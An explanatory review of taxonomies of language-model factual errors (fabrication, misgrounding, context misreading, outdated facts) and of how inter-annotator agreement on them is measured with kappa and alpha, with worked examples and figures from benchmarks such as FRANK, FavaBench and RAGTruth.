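# Can independent annotators agree on which kind of factual error a language model has made?

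## The proposed categories of error and where they overlap

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write statements that are false or unsupported. Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations. Many researchers also sort them into kinds, because the kind of error seems to affect how to fix it. A developer whose system invents sources probably needs a different fix from one whose system misreads them. A scheme for sorting errors is called a taxonomy, and the people who apply it by hand are called annotators. A taxonomy is of little use unless annotators who work independently with the same written definitions tend to put the same error in the same category. Whether they can depends partly on the definitions, which overlap more than the category names suggest.

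Four categories recur. Each has its own reference, meaning the thing against which an annotator checks the statement.

Fabrication is stating as real something that does not exist or never happened. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, describes a New York lawyer who faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. An annotator identifies this kind of error by checking the claim against the real world, here by searching court records and finding no such case.

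Misgrounding is citing a real source for a claim it does not support. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The claim was true when they wrote, and *Miranda* is a real case, but it concerns police questioning. To identify this error, an annotator must compare the claim with the cited source.

Context misreading occurs when a model misreports text that a user or a search system has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article that says the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a model's summary that says the agency rejected it. An annotator needs only the article to check the summary.

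An outdated fact is a statement that was once true but had stopped being true by the time the model answered. For example, "The European Union has 28 member states" was true until the United Kingdom left in January 2020. Annotators again check the statement against the world, but as it was on the date of the answer.

Misgrounding and context misreading can overlap when the source an answer cites is also the text the model was given. Many commercial tools work this way. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and passes them to the model, which writes an answer citing them. In one answer that Magesh and colleagues collected, Westlaw's research tool wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. But the cited passage was describing an announcement by the defendant, the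 company behind the game. Two annotators could both follow the definitions and label this error differently, one as misgrounding because the court's opinion does not support the claim, and the other as context misreading because the model had the passage and misreported it.

### Two older divisions

Most taxonomies build on two divisions that are older than these four labels. One, which came from tasks such as summarisation where the model always works from a source text, separates intrinsic from extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error adds something the source neither supports nor refutes. In the Ebola example, "the agency rejected the vaccine" is intrinsic. Adding "China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine" to a summary of the same article would be extrinsic, even though China did test such vaccines.

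Chatbots often answer without a source text, and their errors then can't be classified as intrinsic or extrinsic. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore divided errors into failures of factuality and failures of faithfulness. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a faithfulness error as a statement inconsistent with the given source, whether or not the statement is true, and a factuality error as a false claim about the world, whatever the source contains.

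The two tests can give opposite results for the same sentence. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) points out that if the supplied text gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is correct but unfaithful. Conversely, an answer that accurately copies an outdated fact from the supplied text is faithful but incorrect. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that passages in question-answering benchmarks often contain outdated facts and make models more likely to give obsolete answers.

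Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set the difference out formally for question answering. Let R be the benchmark's reference answers and c any single claim in the model's answer. Write R ⊨ c when R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c when R contradicts it. The two criteria are then:

- Faithfulness: the answer is a hallucination if, for at least one claim c, R ⊭ c.
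- Factual correctness: the answer is a hallucination if, for at least one claim c, either R ⊨ ¬c, or c is a specific factual claim and is untrue.

The faithfulness criterion is stricter, because R can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Both criteria accept a bare correct answer and reject a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. Asked who wrote *Hamlet*, a model might reply "William Shakespeare, who was born in Stratford-upon-Avon". If the reference reads only "William Shakespeare", the reply is a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not an error under the other. Valjakka and colleagues make the same point about the older terms, noting that being "extrinsic to the source" is different from being "factually incorrect".

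The meaning of "extrinsic" has also shifted. In *The Map of Misbelief*, an extrinsic error has no grounding in the model's training data and so reflects a gap in knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* combines both meanings, defining extrinsic text as text that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input can neither support nor refute. Text can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. For example, a summary that adds a true fact the model learned in training meets the condition about the input but not the one about training data. Two annotators who had learned the term from different papers would label that summary differently.

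The categories are easier to tell apart if each error is described along with the evidence it is judged against. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, distinguishes a source that comes with the task, material that a search retrieves, and world knowledge indexed to a time. Each can support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined, and the same statement can be supported by one and contradicted by another. Context misreading then concerns supplied or retrieved text, and an outdated fact concerns world knowledge at the date of the answer. Misgrounding is harder to place because it looks like a faithfulness error, yet a model without a search tool can cite a source from memory, when it has been given no text to be faithful to.

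### Labels from separate lines of work

The four labels overlap partly because nobody designed them as a set. People who check reference lists and court filings worry mainly about fabrication. *Legal Hallucination*, a benchmark of legal citations, bases its taxonomy on failures in real filings and separates nonexistent cases from misquotations and misrepresented content. The term "misgrounding" comes from evaluations of legal research tools. Context misreading comes from summarisation research, and outdated facts have a separate literature on benchmarks and models that fall behind events.

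No published benchmark appears to score all four together. The test materials in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) come fairly close. They were made by editing about 60% of the cited claims in a long report, using 19 strategies, to introduce factual errors, links to irrelevant pages and links to plausible pages that did not support the claim. But the answer key records only whether each source is relevant and whether it supports the claim, so a planted invention and a planted misreading can get the same mark.

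*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has one of the broader typed schemes, with 11 categories under faithfulness and factuality. Among these, contradiction of the input matches context misreading, and fabricated entities match part of fabrication. The scheme has no category for misgrounding or outdated facts. An annotator could label an outdated fact as a "factual recall error", which covers an incorrect single fact, or as a "factual inference error", whose definition mentions confusion between time periods.

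### Correctness and groundedness in legal research

Magesh and colleagues offer the most careful definition of misgrounding, though their use of "groundedness" differs from the one in computer science. They rate each answer for factual correctness (correct, incorrect, or a refusal) and for groundedness, which is the relation between the answer and its citations. An answer is grounded if its key propositions make valid references to relevant legal documents, ungrounded if it gives no citation for them, and misgrounded if it misinterprets a source it cites or cites one that does not apply. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. A correct answer without citations counts only as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

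In computer science, a grounded answer is one that sticks to the documents the system retrieved, however poor those documents are. Magesh and colleagues also require the documents to be governing law. If a tool retrieves an Ohio ruling for a question about Texas law and summarises it perfectly, a computer scientist would call the answer grounded, but a lawyer following their rubric would call it misgrounded. They chose this definition to judge the search system and the model together, and it is surely the more useful standard for a lawyer who must rely on the result. However, it requires annotators to know the law, and the label no longer isolates what the model did with the retrieved text.

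### One word for several errors

The term "fabrication" is used even less consistently. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 99 articles) or the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law (43 articles) governs a given matter. Alrajeh scores an answer as "fabrication" if it cites an article that exists but is the wrong one, and as "invention" if it cites an article number that the law doesn't have, such as Article 57 of the Saudi law. Alrajeh's "invention" is therefore fabrication as defined above, while Alrajeh's "fabrication" is closer to misgrounding.

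A further label, "fabrication (repealed)", applies when a model describes Article 32 of the Saudi law, which a later decree repealed. This is fabrication in the ordinary sense too if the model makes the content up, but "outdated fact" would fit better if the model reports what the article used to contain. Alrajeh's scoring does not require determining which happened.

The paper also uses "fabrication" more broadly. Its introduction counts nonexistent articles among fabricated citations, and its overall fabrication rate combines citations of wrong, nonexistent and repealed articles. On direct questions, that rate was 60 to 77% for the Saudi law and at most 6% for the GDPR. The rate therefore doesn't measure only how often models make up articles. Alrajeh found that 40% of the wrong citations on answerable Saudi questions were within three articles of the right one, and describes the models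 as staying within the law's existing article numbers.

Other authors draw the line elsewhere again:

- In *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, a real paper listed with the wrong authors gets the same "hallucinated" label as a paper that does not exist.
- Xu and colleagues define fact fabrication by whether anyone can verify the content, so the category takes in unverifiable quotations from real people.
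- Magesh and colleagues reserve "fabricated" in their rubric for citations to nonexistent sources, yet under the heading "Fabrications" they discuss an answer that attributes a legal doctrine to a real case about a different doctrine. Their own rubric would make that misgrounding.

The name given to an error can change what people believe about a system. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers written by AI agents that run experiments and report the results. Only 21 of 135 papers in a public benchmark had passed an integrity check, and commentary on such results tended to describe the failures as invented data. The team labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five used a number that existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, an error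 similar to misgrounding. The sample is small and comes from one benchmark, but "fabrication" was the wrong name for most of the unsupported claims in it.

Misgrounding can itself be divided into several kinds of error. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) excludes invented references and still uses nine categories for the ways a citation can misrepresent a real source. Some cover contradictions, such as a changed number or a reversed finding, while others cover claims that nothing in the source supports. The earlier distinction between contradicting a source and adding to it therefore also applies within misgrounding. Liu and colleagues also found that "misinterpretation" in one earlier scheme overlapped with "oversimplify" in another and "change concept" in a third. They replaced it with two narrower categories, for citations that overgeneralise a finding and citations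 that narrow it too far.

### A hard case: abortion law after *Dobbs*

Three of the four labels could each apply to an answer from Lexis+ AI, one of the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues examined. The answer relied on the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992 and overruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. The correct answer was rational basis review, a test far easier for a state to pass. Lexis+ AI linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, and relied on that opinion's description of *Casey* without citing *Casey* itself.

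An annotator who first compares the claim with the facts will call this error an outdated fact. It easily fits the definition because the undue burden standard was the law for thirty years but no longer was when Lexis+ AI went on sale in October 2023.

An annotator who starts from the citation opens *Reynolds* and asks whether it supports the claim. Read literally, it does, because the opinion describes the standard. The rubric also accepts indirect support, in which the cited document cites an applicable one. But *Casey* is no longer applicable, and the researchers coded citations to overruled cases as misgrounded. *Reynolds* was not overruled, and the tool's own citation list marked it with a symbol for good law. The annotator has to decide whether a case that is still good law can support a claim by describing a rule that is not, and "misgrounded" is a reasonable decision.

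Someone who starts from the supplied text will ask whether the model misread it. If the passage described *Casey* as background and the model presented it as current law, the model confused what a court describes with what it holds. Magesh and colleagues found several errors of this general kind. If the passage instead treated *Casey* as binding, the model read it correctly and the passage was out of date. An outsider cannot tell which happened, because the legal tools list the documents they retrieved but not which passages they gave the model.

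The rubric formally avoids the problem by assigning no groundedness label to incorrect answers, so this one is labelled "incorrect" and therefore counts as a hallucination. The researchers measured agreement between labellers only on the final outcome (correct, incomplete or hallucinated), which could not show whether they disagreed about the kind of error.

A second tool, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, made the same mistake about the undue burden standard with different citations. It cited three articles that all discuss the reversal of *Casey*, including one that mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. Misgrounding is much easier to defend as a label here, and so is context misreading if the relevant paragraphs reached the model. Both answers make the same false claim about the law, but the content of the cited documents differs, so an annotator who sees only the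 answer lacks the information needed to label it. Even with all that information, two careful people could agree on every fact about the *Reynolds* answer and still choose different labels, because the four definitions don't establish which reference comes first.

### Attempts to line the taxonomies up

Two groups have looked for a table that translates between the schemes' categories. Such a table would solve much of the problem if the schemes differed only in their names for the same errors.

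Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, collected 15 papers with error schemes, ten of them for machine translation and the rest for summarisation and for turning data into text. The schemes had between 5 and 45 error types. They first merged only the categories that seemed identical in scope, which left 40 types, and then merged the very similar ones, which left 15. Agreement between the schemes was virtually complete only at the top level, where errors of content divide into omission, addition and substitution, and was weaker below it. Huidrom and Belz define these three types by how an annotator would fix them, which is by adding something to the output for an omission, removing something for an addition, and replacing something for a substitution.

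Their result covers only tasks in which the input determines what the output should contain. They note that factual incorrectness is irrelevant in such tasks because the input is the only reference. Context misreading clearly fits under substitution in their scheme, but outdated facts and bad citations have no clear category. They had not yet tested whether annotators could apply the merged taxonomy, so the consensus they found is among the researchers who designed the schemes.

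Belikova and Rykov later compared benchmarks built mostly for large language models and found recurring groups of error categories. One group covers conflicts with the evidence, under names such as "contradiction", "conflict" and "unwanted intrinsic". Another covers unsupported additions, called "baseless information" in RAGTruth, "out-of-article" in FRANK, and "invented" or "unverifiable" in FAVA-Bench. They call the correspondences "many-to-many rather than exact equivalences", since each label's meaning depends on the task, the evidence available and the annotation rules.

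FAVA-Bench has two categories where RAGTruth has "baseless information", but only RAGTruth splits these errors by how obvious they are. FActScore, which checks biographies and other long answers fact by fact, has only "supported" and "unsupported", so contradicted and unverifiable facts get the same label. The classification of a whole benchmark can also depend on the definition used. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classes RAGTruth as a benchmark of intrinsic errors, although two of its four labels are for baseless information, which the older definition would make extrinsic.

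The only distinction that holds up in both comparisons is roughly the old one between contradicting a source and adding to it. Fabrication, misgrounding and outdated fact do not reduce to that distinction, and no published table maps one benchmark's definitions of them onto another's. An agreement figure for "fabrication" in one study is therefore evidence about that study's definition, and may be only weak evidence about a category of the same name elsewhere.

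## How agreement between annotators is measured

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two annotators give the same label. This percentage is hard to compare between studies because some agreement happens by chance, and the amount varies. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, attributes this variation to the number of categories and how common each one is. Two people who label at random will agree on half the items if there are two equally likely categories, but on only a third if there are three. If there are two categories, 95% of the errors are fabrications, and both people label at random in that proportion, they will agree on 90.5% of the errors (0.95² + 0.05²), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

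### Kappa and its relatives

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance. Then:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

For each category, the share of items that one annotator put there is multiplied by the share that the other put there. Pe, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum of these products. Kappa's numerator is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and its denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative if the annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

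Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, illustrates kappa's correction for chance agreement with three invented observers. Observer A answers "no" for 80 of 100 subjects. B and C each agree with A on 80% of the subjects, but C answers "no" every time. Kappa is 0.37 for A and B and exactly 0 for A and C.

Cohen's formula covers two annotators. For more than two, Fleiss's kappa uses the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item. If two of three annotators choose "fabrication" and the third chooses "misgrounding", one pair in three agrees. The average of these shares over all items is the observed agreement, and the rest of the formula is the same. Many papers call this statistic "kappa", though strictly it extends an older one, Scott's pi, which computes chance agreement from all annotators' pooled labels.

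Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement. It is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle missing labels, and it lets researchers count some disagreements as less serious than others. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, James (2026) treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label every item, but by Artstein and Poesio's derivation it is closer to Scott's pi. The difference is usually small, and all of these statistics come to 0.39 in the example below.

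### A worked example

Suppose two annotators each sort the same 100 statements, all known to be errors, into the four categories. The numbers are invented.

| Annotator A ↓ / Annotator B → | Fabrication | Misgrounding | Context misreading | Outdated fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 40 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 55 |
| Misgrounding | 6 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
| Context misreading | 5 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 17 |
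| Outdated fact | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 53 | 24 | 18 | 5 | 100 |

The annotators agree on the errors along the diagonal, 40 + 12 + 7 + 3, so Po is 0.62. Chance agreement is (0.55 × 0.53) + (0.22 × 0.24) + (0.17 × 0.18) + (0.06 × 0.05), or 0.378, and most of it comes from fabrication. Kappa is therefore (0.62 − 0.378)/(1 − 0.378), or 0.39, which is probably lower than a reader would expect from "62% agreement" alone.

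A sample of 100 errors also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Bland gives an approximate standard error for kappa, where n is the number of items:

SE(κ) = √[Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)]

Here the standard error is 0.078, so a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from 0.24 to 0.54. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 either way would require labels for about 940 factual errors. The formula is approximate because it treats chance agreement as known, although researchers estimate it from the same labels. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, reported that earlier published formulas were wrong and seemed to overstate the standard error, so intervals of this kind are more likely to be too wide than too narrow.

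Merging categories changes the result even though no annotator changes a label. If misgrounding and context misreading become one category, the eight errors on which the annotators split between those two categories count as agreements. Observed agreement rises to 70%, chance agreement to 45.8%, and kappa to about 0.45.

It is also possible to take one category at a time and ask only whether each annotator chose it:

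| Category against all the rest | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 72% | 50.3% | 0.44 |
| Misgrounding | 78% | 64.6% | 0.38 |
| Context misreading | 79% | 71.1% | 0.27 |
| Outdated fact | 95% | 89.6% | 0.52 |

Fabrication has the lowest percentage agreement but the second-highest kappa. The kappa of 0.52 for outdated facts is not very reliable, because it is based on only three errors that both annotators put in that category and five that only one of them did. The formula gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and Bland recommends using it only when there are more than five disagreements.

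### Why published figures are hard to compare

Kappa depends on how common each category is, even when the annotators are equally good. Bland shows this with a simple model of a yes-or-no label. Let p be the true share of "yes" items and q the probability that an annotator labels any given item correctly, and suppose that the annotators make their mistakes independently. Then:

κ = p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

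If two annotators each judge correctly 90% of the time whether an error is a fabrication, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of errors however common fabrications are. But kappa will be 0.64 if half the errors are fabrications, 0.39 if a tenth are, and 0.25 if a twentieth are. A study of legal citations and a study of news summaries could therefore report very different kappas for "fabrication" with equally accurate annotators, if fabrications make up a larger share of the errors in one than in the other.

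Kappa can be close to zero even when annotators almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a clinical checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they reached 97% agreement but a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.027, because nearly all the answers were the same. On five other items they agreed completely, so there was too little variation to calculate kappa.

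Researchers disagree about whether such low values are misleading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, also reports raw agreement because a dominant label can lower kappa and alpha even when judges often match. Artstein and Poesio think the low values are justified, because reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and two people who label almost everything "fabrication" have not shown that they can. They show that when one category is very common and the other is rare, kappa is approximately the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. That seems the right measure if the question is whether people can recognise an outdated fact. It is still useful to report the percentage agreement, and better to report the full table, because readers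 can't tell from kappa alone whether the disagreement comes from a rare category or from general confusion.

Easy items can raise kappa. *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement* (Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern, 1996) compared diagnoses of drug dependence under two editions of the American psychiatric manual, using interviews with 370 substance users. For opiates, kappa was 0.90 across the whole group, about a sixth of whom had the diagnosis, but 0.73 among people who met at least one criterion for dependence. The whole group included many people who were easy to rule out under both editions.

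The same thing can happen with model errors if "no error" counts as a category. If the worked example also included 900 correct statements that both annotators recognised as correct, observed agreement would be 96.2%, chance agreement would be 81.4%, and kappa would rise from 0.39 to 0.80. The annotators would be no better at telling error types apart, and the higher kappa would mostly reflect their success at telling errors from correct statements.

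Some researchers avoid this by scoring typing only on errors that every annotator detected. This separates agreement on kind from agreement on detection, but it drops the errors that somebody missed, which are probably harder to classify too. Suppose A had marked 130 errors in a set of answers and B 120, and the 100 in the table were the ones both marked. Together they would have marked 150 different statements, and agreed on both the existence and the kind of error for only 62 of them, or 41%. The typing kappa of 0.39 would be accurate for the 100 shared errors but would leave out the other 50.

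The number of categories affects kappa less predictably. If two annotators are each right 85% of the time, the categories are equally common, and mistakes are spread evenly among them, then kappa is 0.49 with two categories and 0.66 with five, because chance agreement falls. But in practice annotators tend to confuse similar categories, and then finer distinctions lower kappa. Artstein and Poesio give several examples from word-sense labelling, where dictionaries draw finer distinctions than most people can follow. In one French study, merging senses raised kappa for nouns from around 0.45 to 0.86. Artstein and Poesio caution that merging categories afterwards differs from running a study with fewer categories, because annotators might have divided the items differently if they had seen the shorter list.

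Ordinary kappa also assumes one label per item. Someone labelling the Lexis+ AI answer about abortion law might reasonably want to choose both "misgrounding" and "outdated fact". If a second annotator chooses only "misgrounding", the amount of disagreement depends on the scoring rule:

- Requiring identical sets of labels makes it a complete disagreement, with a distance of 1.
- The Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared labels divided by the number of different labels used, gives 1/2.
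- A rule by the computational linguist Rebecca Passonneau gives 1/3 whenever one set contains the other.
- MASI, a later measure of Passonneau's that multiplies the previous two distances, gives 1/6.

Researchers can use any of these distances in Krippendorff's alpha, and one that penalizes partial disagreement less will often produce a higher value from the same labels. If a study instead makes annotators choose a single label, the statistic is simpler, but the choice between two defensible labels may be nearly arbitrary.

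Two annotators can find the same mistake but mark different spans of text. For example, one might mark "in 1998" and the other only "1998". James describes a common measure, F1, which treats one annotator's spans as the answer key and scores the other's against them. In this example, F1 is 0 if spans must match exactly and 0.67 if shared words are counted. F1 also does not correct for agreement by chance.

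Alpha can depend heavily on how annotations are compared. Artstein and Poesio asked people to mark the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. Alpha was between 0.45 and 0.55 when they compared the sets of words marked, 0.998 when they compared where the stretches began in the dialogue as a whole, and 0.167 when they measured those starting points relative to the referring word. Most stretches lay close to the referring word, so almost any two marked for the same word were near each other on the scale of the whole dialogue, which explains the 0.998.

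### The verbal scales

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually using the scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Bland prefers a slightly adapted version by the statistician Douglas Altman, because Landis and Koch's label "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true.

| Scale | Below 0 | Up to 0.20 | Up to 0.40 | Up to 0.60 | Up to 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
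|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Poor | Slight | Fair | Moderate | Substantial | Almost perfect |
| Altman | No label | Poor | Fair | Moderate | Good | Very good |

Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary". They offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. Computational linguists have mostly followed a convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, under which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but inadequate to many computational linguists. Psychiatrists have argued for decades over what kappa is acceptable.

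Labels such as "fair" and "moderate" also hide what makes kappa values hard to compare. In the worked example, agreement is "fair" with four categories and "moderate" with three, and the confidence interval for the four-category figure includes values from both ranges. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, calculated kappa for diagnosticians who correctly classify 80% of both positive and negative cases. Kappa is 0.36 if half the cases are positive and 0.17 if a tenth are, so a researcher who relied on the labels might reject a useful procedure.

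Uebersax also objects to the chance correction. Pe is the agreement that would occur if everyone labelled at random, and once it is clear that nobody did, the size of kappa has no obvious meaning. This is a fair criticism of treating kappa as an absolute measure of agreement. It applies less to comparisons within one study, where the same people label the same errors under two sets of definitions and the base rates stay roughly fixed.

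Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 ensured annotation of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose. They recommend that researchers publish the table of labels and describe how they collected them. For error categories, the table is much more useful than an adjective describing the level of agreement, because readers can use it to recompute kappa after merging or removing a category.

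### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence of reliability only under certain conditions. Artstein and Poesio summarise the requirements of Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient. There must be at least three annotators, chosen by stated criteria, and they must work separately, following written instructions fixed beforehand. Annotators who discuss hard cases and then vote will agree more, but their agreement no longer shows that the instructions work. Long-standing colleagues may also agree because they know what the project is for, while outsiders with the same instructions might not.

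Annotators can agree perfectly on a category that isn't valid. A category is valid if it picks out something real, such as errors with a shared cause. If annotators had to label every error containing a number as "fabrication", kappa would be close to 1, but the label would group an invented court case with a misread date and an obsolete population figure.

Less artificial rules carry the same risk. In Alrajeh's study of data protection law, anyone with a copy of the statute can check whether an article number exists, so annotators should easily distinguish citations of the wrong existing article from citations of nonexistent ones. But their agreement would not show whether a model produces the two errors by different processes. It might produce both by generating a plausible number, which sometimes falls within the statute's range and sometimes outside it.

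Low agreement is hard to interpret because it can have several causes. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. James adds that disagreement can reflect real ambiguity in the material, as it may well do in the abortion law answer. A rule about which reference to check first would raise kappa in such cases, but it would not show that the chosen label was more informative.

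To test validity, researchers need evidence from outside the annotation. Uebersax recommends comparing ordinary diagnoses with a more definitive source where one exists, and notes that psychiatry usually lacks one. For model errors, such sources are sometimes available. Court records can show that a case the model cited does not exist, and a log of the retrieved passages can show what text the model was given. Neither shows why the model wrote what it did, so researchers need experiments on the model itself to test whether two categories have different causes.

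## Agreement reported by general benchmarks

Teams that build benchmarks of model errors usually have people label some of the errors by hand, and many publish how often those people agreed. Wherever a team measured agreement on whether there was an error separately from agreement on its type, agreement on the type was lower. The gap is large in some benchmarks, but it tends to be small where annotators had help, such as a verified answer, the original sentence next to an altered one, or another person's label to check.

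### FRANK and its three kappas

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), which predates ChatGPT, presents a dataset of 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles, with factual errors labeled by type. At least one factual error appeared in 60% of the summaries. Three crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared each sentence with the article. Workers had to take a tutorial and score above 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers kept testing them with artificial errors during the work.

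Workers first decided whether each sentence was factual, meaning consistent with the article. If it wasn't, they chose from seven categories of error and an "other" option. The seven categories were a wrong relation, a wrong entity, a wrong circumstance (such as a date or place), a faulty reference (such as a pronoun that refers to nothing), a false link between statements, information from outside the article, and grammar so bad that the sentence means nothing.

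One of the researchers' own examples shows how these error types can overlap. The source article is about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Ebola vaccine, but it also says that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year. The researchers classify the summary sentence "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019" as an entity error, because replacing "COVID-19" with "Ebola" would correct it. But a worker who compared the sentence with the article's statement about COVID-19 could reasonably decide that "was approved" is the mistake, which would make it a relation error.

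Across all 4,942 sentences, Fleiss's kappa was 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual. Pagnoni and colleagues also report that 91% of annotators agreed with the majority, which corresponds to about 82% agreement between any two annotators. But majority agreement can't fall below 67% when three people choose between two labels. The figures for error type cover only the sentences that all three annotators had called not factual. Kappa on the eight categories was 0.39, and 73.9% of annotators agreed with the majority. Leaving out the errors that only one or two annotators noticed probably raised both figures.

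A third figure from this paper, a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, measures agreement between the majority label of the three workers and one expert's label on 201 items. Pagnoni and colleagues make clear in their introduction that this was agreement on whether the text was factual, not on the type of error. People often misquote the figure as the paper's level of agreement.

A majority vote corrects many individual mistakes, so it can agree closely with an expert even when the voters often disagree with each other. If three workers each judge 90% of sentences correctly and make their mistakes independently, any two will agree on 82%, as in FRANK, but their majority will be right on 97.2%. With FRANK's mix of sentences, kappa would be 0.58 between workers and about 0.93 between their majority and an expert who made no mistakes. The 0.86 is therefore good evidence that the majority label can serve as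 an answer key, though it is of little use for judging whether two people working separately would agree. Pagnoni and colleagues rightly compare the 0.86 with an earlier study's figures for crowd workers against experts, which were 0.65 with three workers and at most 0.74 with more than nine.

Pagnoni and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which annotators rated whole summaries on a scale. Annotators agreed less than they did on single sentences, and the ratings didn't show where in a summary the error was. Pagnoni and colleagues don't give the pilot's figures, but the lower agreement makes sense, because a rating of a whole summary also depends on how heavily each person weighs one bad sentence among three.

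### Chatbot answers and supplied documents

In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) had annotators check answers to open questions against whatever they could find on the web. This is harder than checking a news summary, where annotators have the article in front of them. The paper's benchmark, FavaBench, contains answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. The annotators were twenty students, half of them graduate students in language processing, who received 45 minutes of training. Two students labelled each answer.

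FavaBench has six error categories. Three are for contradictions of the evidence: a wrong entity, a wrong relation, and a sentence too wrong to fix by changing a phrase. The other three are for invented things, subjective statements and unverifiable claims. The student annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, and 60.3% on the exact type.

Mishra and colleagues say they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, but they report percentages. The 75.1% would correspond to a kappa of 0.50 if half the sentences contained errors, but only 0.22 if a fifth did. The 60.3% is harder to convert because it isn't clear which sentences it covers. If it covers only errors that both students marked, the published frequencies of the six types imply chance agreement of about 30% and a kappa of about 0.43, close to FRANK's 0.39.

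Two FavaBench categories, "invented" and "unverifiable", matter especially for fabrication, and Mishra and colleagues describe them as highly related. A statement is invented if the annotator can verify that its main subject doesn't exist, and unverifiable if the annotator finds no evidence either way. They give Lionel Messi's "famous airplane kick" as an example of an invention, and the claim that Messi enjoys singing to his family as an example of an unverifiable statement. But it is hard to prove that no such kick exists, so the choice between the two labels can depend on how long the annotator searched.

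Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, studied answers that models wrote from supplied text, which avoided the need for web searches. They collected nearly 18,000 responses from six models, covering question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses. They used a professional vendor to hire annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields. Two annotators labelled each response, marking spans and sorting them into four types: evident conflict with the text, subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information.

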